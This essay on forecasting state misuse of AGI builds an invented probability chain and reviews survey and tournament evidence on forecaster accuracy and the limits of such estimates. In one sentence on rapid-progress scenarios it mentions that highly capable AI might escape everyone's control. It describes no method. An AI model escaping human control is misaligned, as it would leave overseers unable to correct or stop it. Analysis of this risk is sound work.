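A forecast of when a hostile state will cause harm with AGI has to cover the state's access to the system and its decision to use it, as well as the date AGI is developed. Access can't be assumed, because Metaculus users give only an 11 per cent chance that the group that develops the first AGI will be part of a government project.

The calculation below does this for one state and one kind of attack by 2030. All the numbers are invented, and each is conditional on the earlier steps having happened.

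| Case | Capability exists | State has access | Leaders decide to use it | Result is catastrophic | Whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.45% |
| Capability more likely by 2030 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.81% |
| Leaders more willing | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.8% |
| Both changes | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 3.2% |

Raising the chance of the capability from 0.5 to 0.9 would mean a dramatic change in AI forecasts, but it would multiply the overall probability by only 1.8, while raising the chance of a decision from 0.05 to 0.2 would quadruple it. The smaller probability has more room to grow, in principle twentyfold, whereas one that is already 0.5 can at most double. Once a capability is likely to exist within the period, its exact date matters less than what the state's leaders want and fear.

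Timelines matter more when a state is still unlikely to have the capability, because raising that probability from 0.1 to 0.5 would multiply the overall estimate by five. An earlier date also gives leaders more time to decide to attack. If the chance that they decide to attack is 2 per cent in any year, the chance that they do so before 2030 is 2 per cent for a state that gets the AI one year before then, and nearly 6 per cent for one that gets it three years before.

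Survey respondents seem to think capability affects the later steps as well. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* reports a small survey about programs that spread by themselves between computers. When respondents assumed the relevant AI capability was widely available, their median probability of an attack causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.08 per cent with slow progress and 1 per cent with rapid progress.

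Raising the first number in the invented chain from 0.5 to 1 could not produce that increase on its own. But the institute's rapid scenario describes AI that matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical work. Such AI would offer a state more to gain, could do more damage, and might escape everyone's control. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) objects that even the slow scenario in an earlier survey came close to AGI by 2030. If the experts pictured something similar this time, 0.08 per cent is not a good estimate of the risk from AI that barely improves.

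Published risk assessments use the same kind of chain. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) estimates the harm from catastrophic terrorism by multiplying how often groups attempt attacks, how often they succeed and how severe the results are. Anthropic's estimate for novel biological weapons had a similar structure. Analysts can count past terrorist attempts, but no state has ever tried to destroy another with advanced AI. The figure for a government's decision to try therefore has the least evidence behind it, and in the invented example it could also change the result the most.

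### How accurate the forecasters have been

The 2022 tournament is the best test of such forecasts so far, because some of its short-term questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers 38 of the 172 questions. Participants badly underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probabilities they gave to results that AI went on to achieve.

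| Test | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts did better here, but across all 38 questions they and the superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, the experts more so. The experts expected clean hydrogen to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but the actual price was $7.50. The experts also predicted faster progress in AI than the superforecasters did, and there their forecasts were closer to the truth.

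Individual participants did no better than two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. These rules were hard to beat because many of the questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The group's median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it still did not beat extending the trend.

The most important finding about AI catastrophes is that people's short-term accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risk. Accuracy on the first 38 questions is therefore not a reason to trust either the optimists or the pessimists more.

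Forecasters who underestimated AI progress did not necessarily underestimate AI's dangers by the same factor. A forecaster who thought an AI gold medal unlikely by 2025 should now expect powerful AI sooner, which raises the first probability in the chain. But the medal is not evidence about whether a government would attack.

Forecasts of AGI have also been too early. Metaculus once put the weaker form of AGI at January 2026, about 25 years earlier than the date it gave in 2020, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. Its later forecast has a median of September 2027, 20 months after that.

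80,000 Hours argues that disagreement among experts is no reason to ignore a risk. It compares doing so to boarding a plane that 30 per cent of experts expect to explode. The comparison is persuasive for precautions that cost little, such as better security at AI companies. It helps less with decisions such as whether to sabotage a rival's data centres, because a passenger can safely stay on the ground, while a government may face serious danger whichever choice it makes.

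### Why the estimates are hard to improve

People tend to find a detailed story more believable than a bare statement, although every added detail makes the story less likely. A cyberattack by some state on some power grid must be at least as probable as a Chinese attack on the American grid during a crisis over Taiwan, but the Taiwan scenario is easier to imagine. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their experts may have found security disasters easier to picture than gradual social changes. When the whole panel chose the three risks that worried them most, 26.8 per cent of experts selected weapons and cyberattacks, more than selected any other risk.

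Forecasters choose their periods for convenience. Saeri and colleagues chose five years because it was short enough for experts to draw on visible trends and long enough for AI to change substantially. Others use 2050 or 2100 because they are round numbers. The Delphi period ends in September 2030, two months before the Metaculus median for the first general AI system. If Metaculus users are right about that date and the worst dangers come after AGI, most of those dangers would fall outside the period. A low probability of harm by 2030 would then be weak evidence that the risk is low through 2035.

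Rare events also give forecasters little feedback. Suppose someone thinks the five-year chance of a catastrophe is equally likely to be 21 per cent or 1 per cent. If five years pass without one, the probability they give to the higher figure falls only from 50 to 44 per cent. A weather forecaster who made an error of that size about the daily chance of rain would discover it within weeks.

Long-range political forecasts take decades to check, even when the events are not rare. In 2022 and 2023, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues were still analysing expert forecasts from research that began in 1988 (*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*). Forecasters can practise on smaller questions in the meantime, such as the one about state cyberattacks, but skill at predicting small disruptions may not carry over to an unprecedented war.

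Secrecy makes a hostile government's decisions even harder to predict. Only 12 of the Delphi study's experts reported working for a government, and 79 per cent of the panel came from Europe or North America. The American practitioners in Tkeshelashvili and colleagues' study may know more about foreign programmes, but they could not publish classified evidence, and readers cannot tell which answers rest on it. The researchers recruited them through professional networks, so people who already worried about AI may have been more likely to take part.

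Even complete access to a rival's files might not reveal what its leader would do in a future crisis. But one good source can suddenly change an estimate of a programme that already exists, as Vladimir Pasechnik's defection did for the Soviet biological weapons programme. A forecast made from public evidence a year before he defected would have missed most of the danger.
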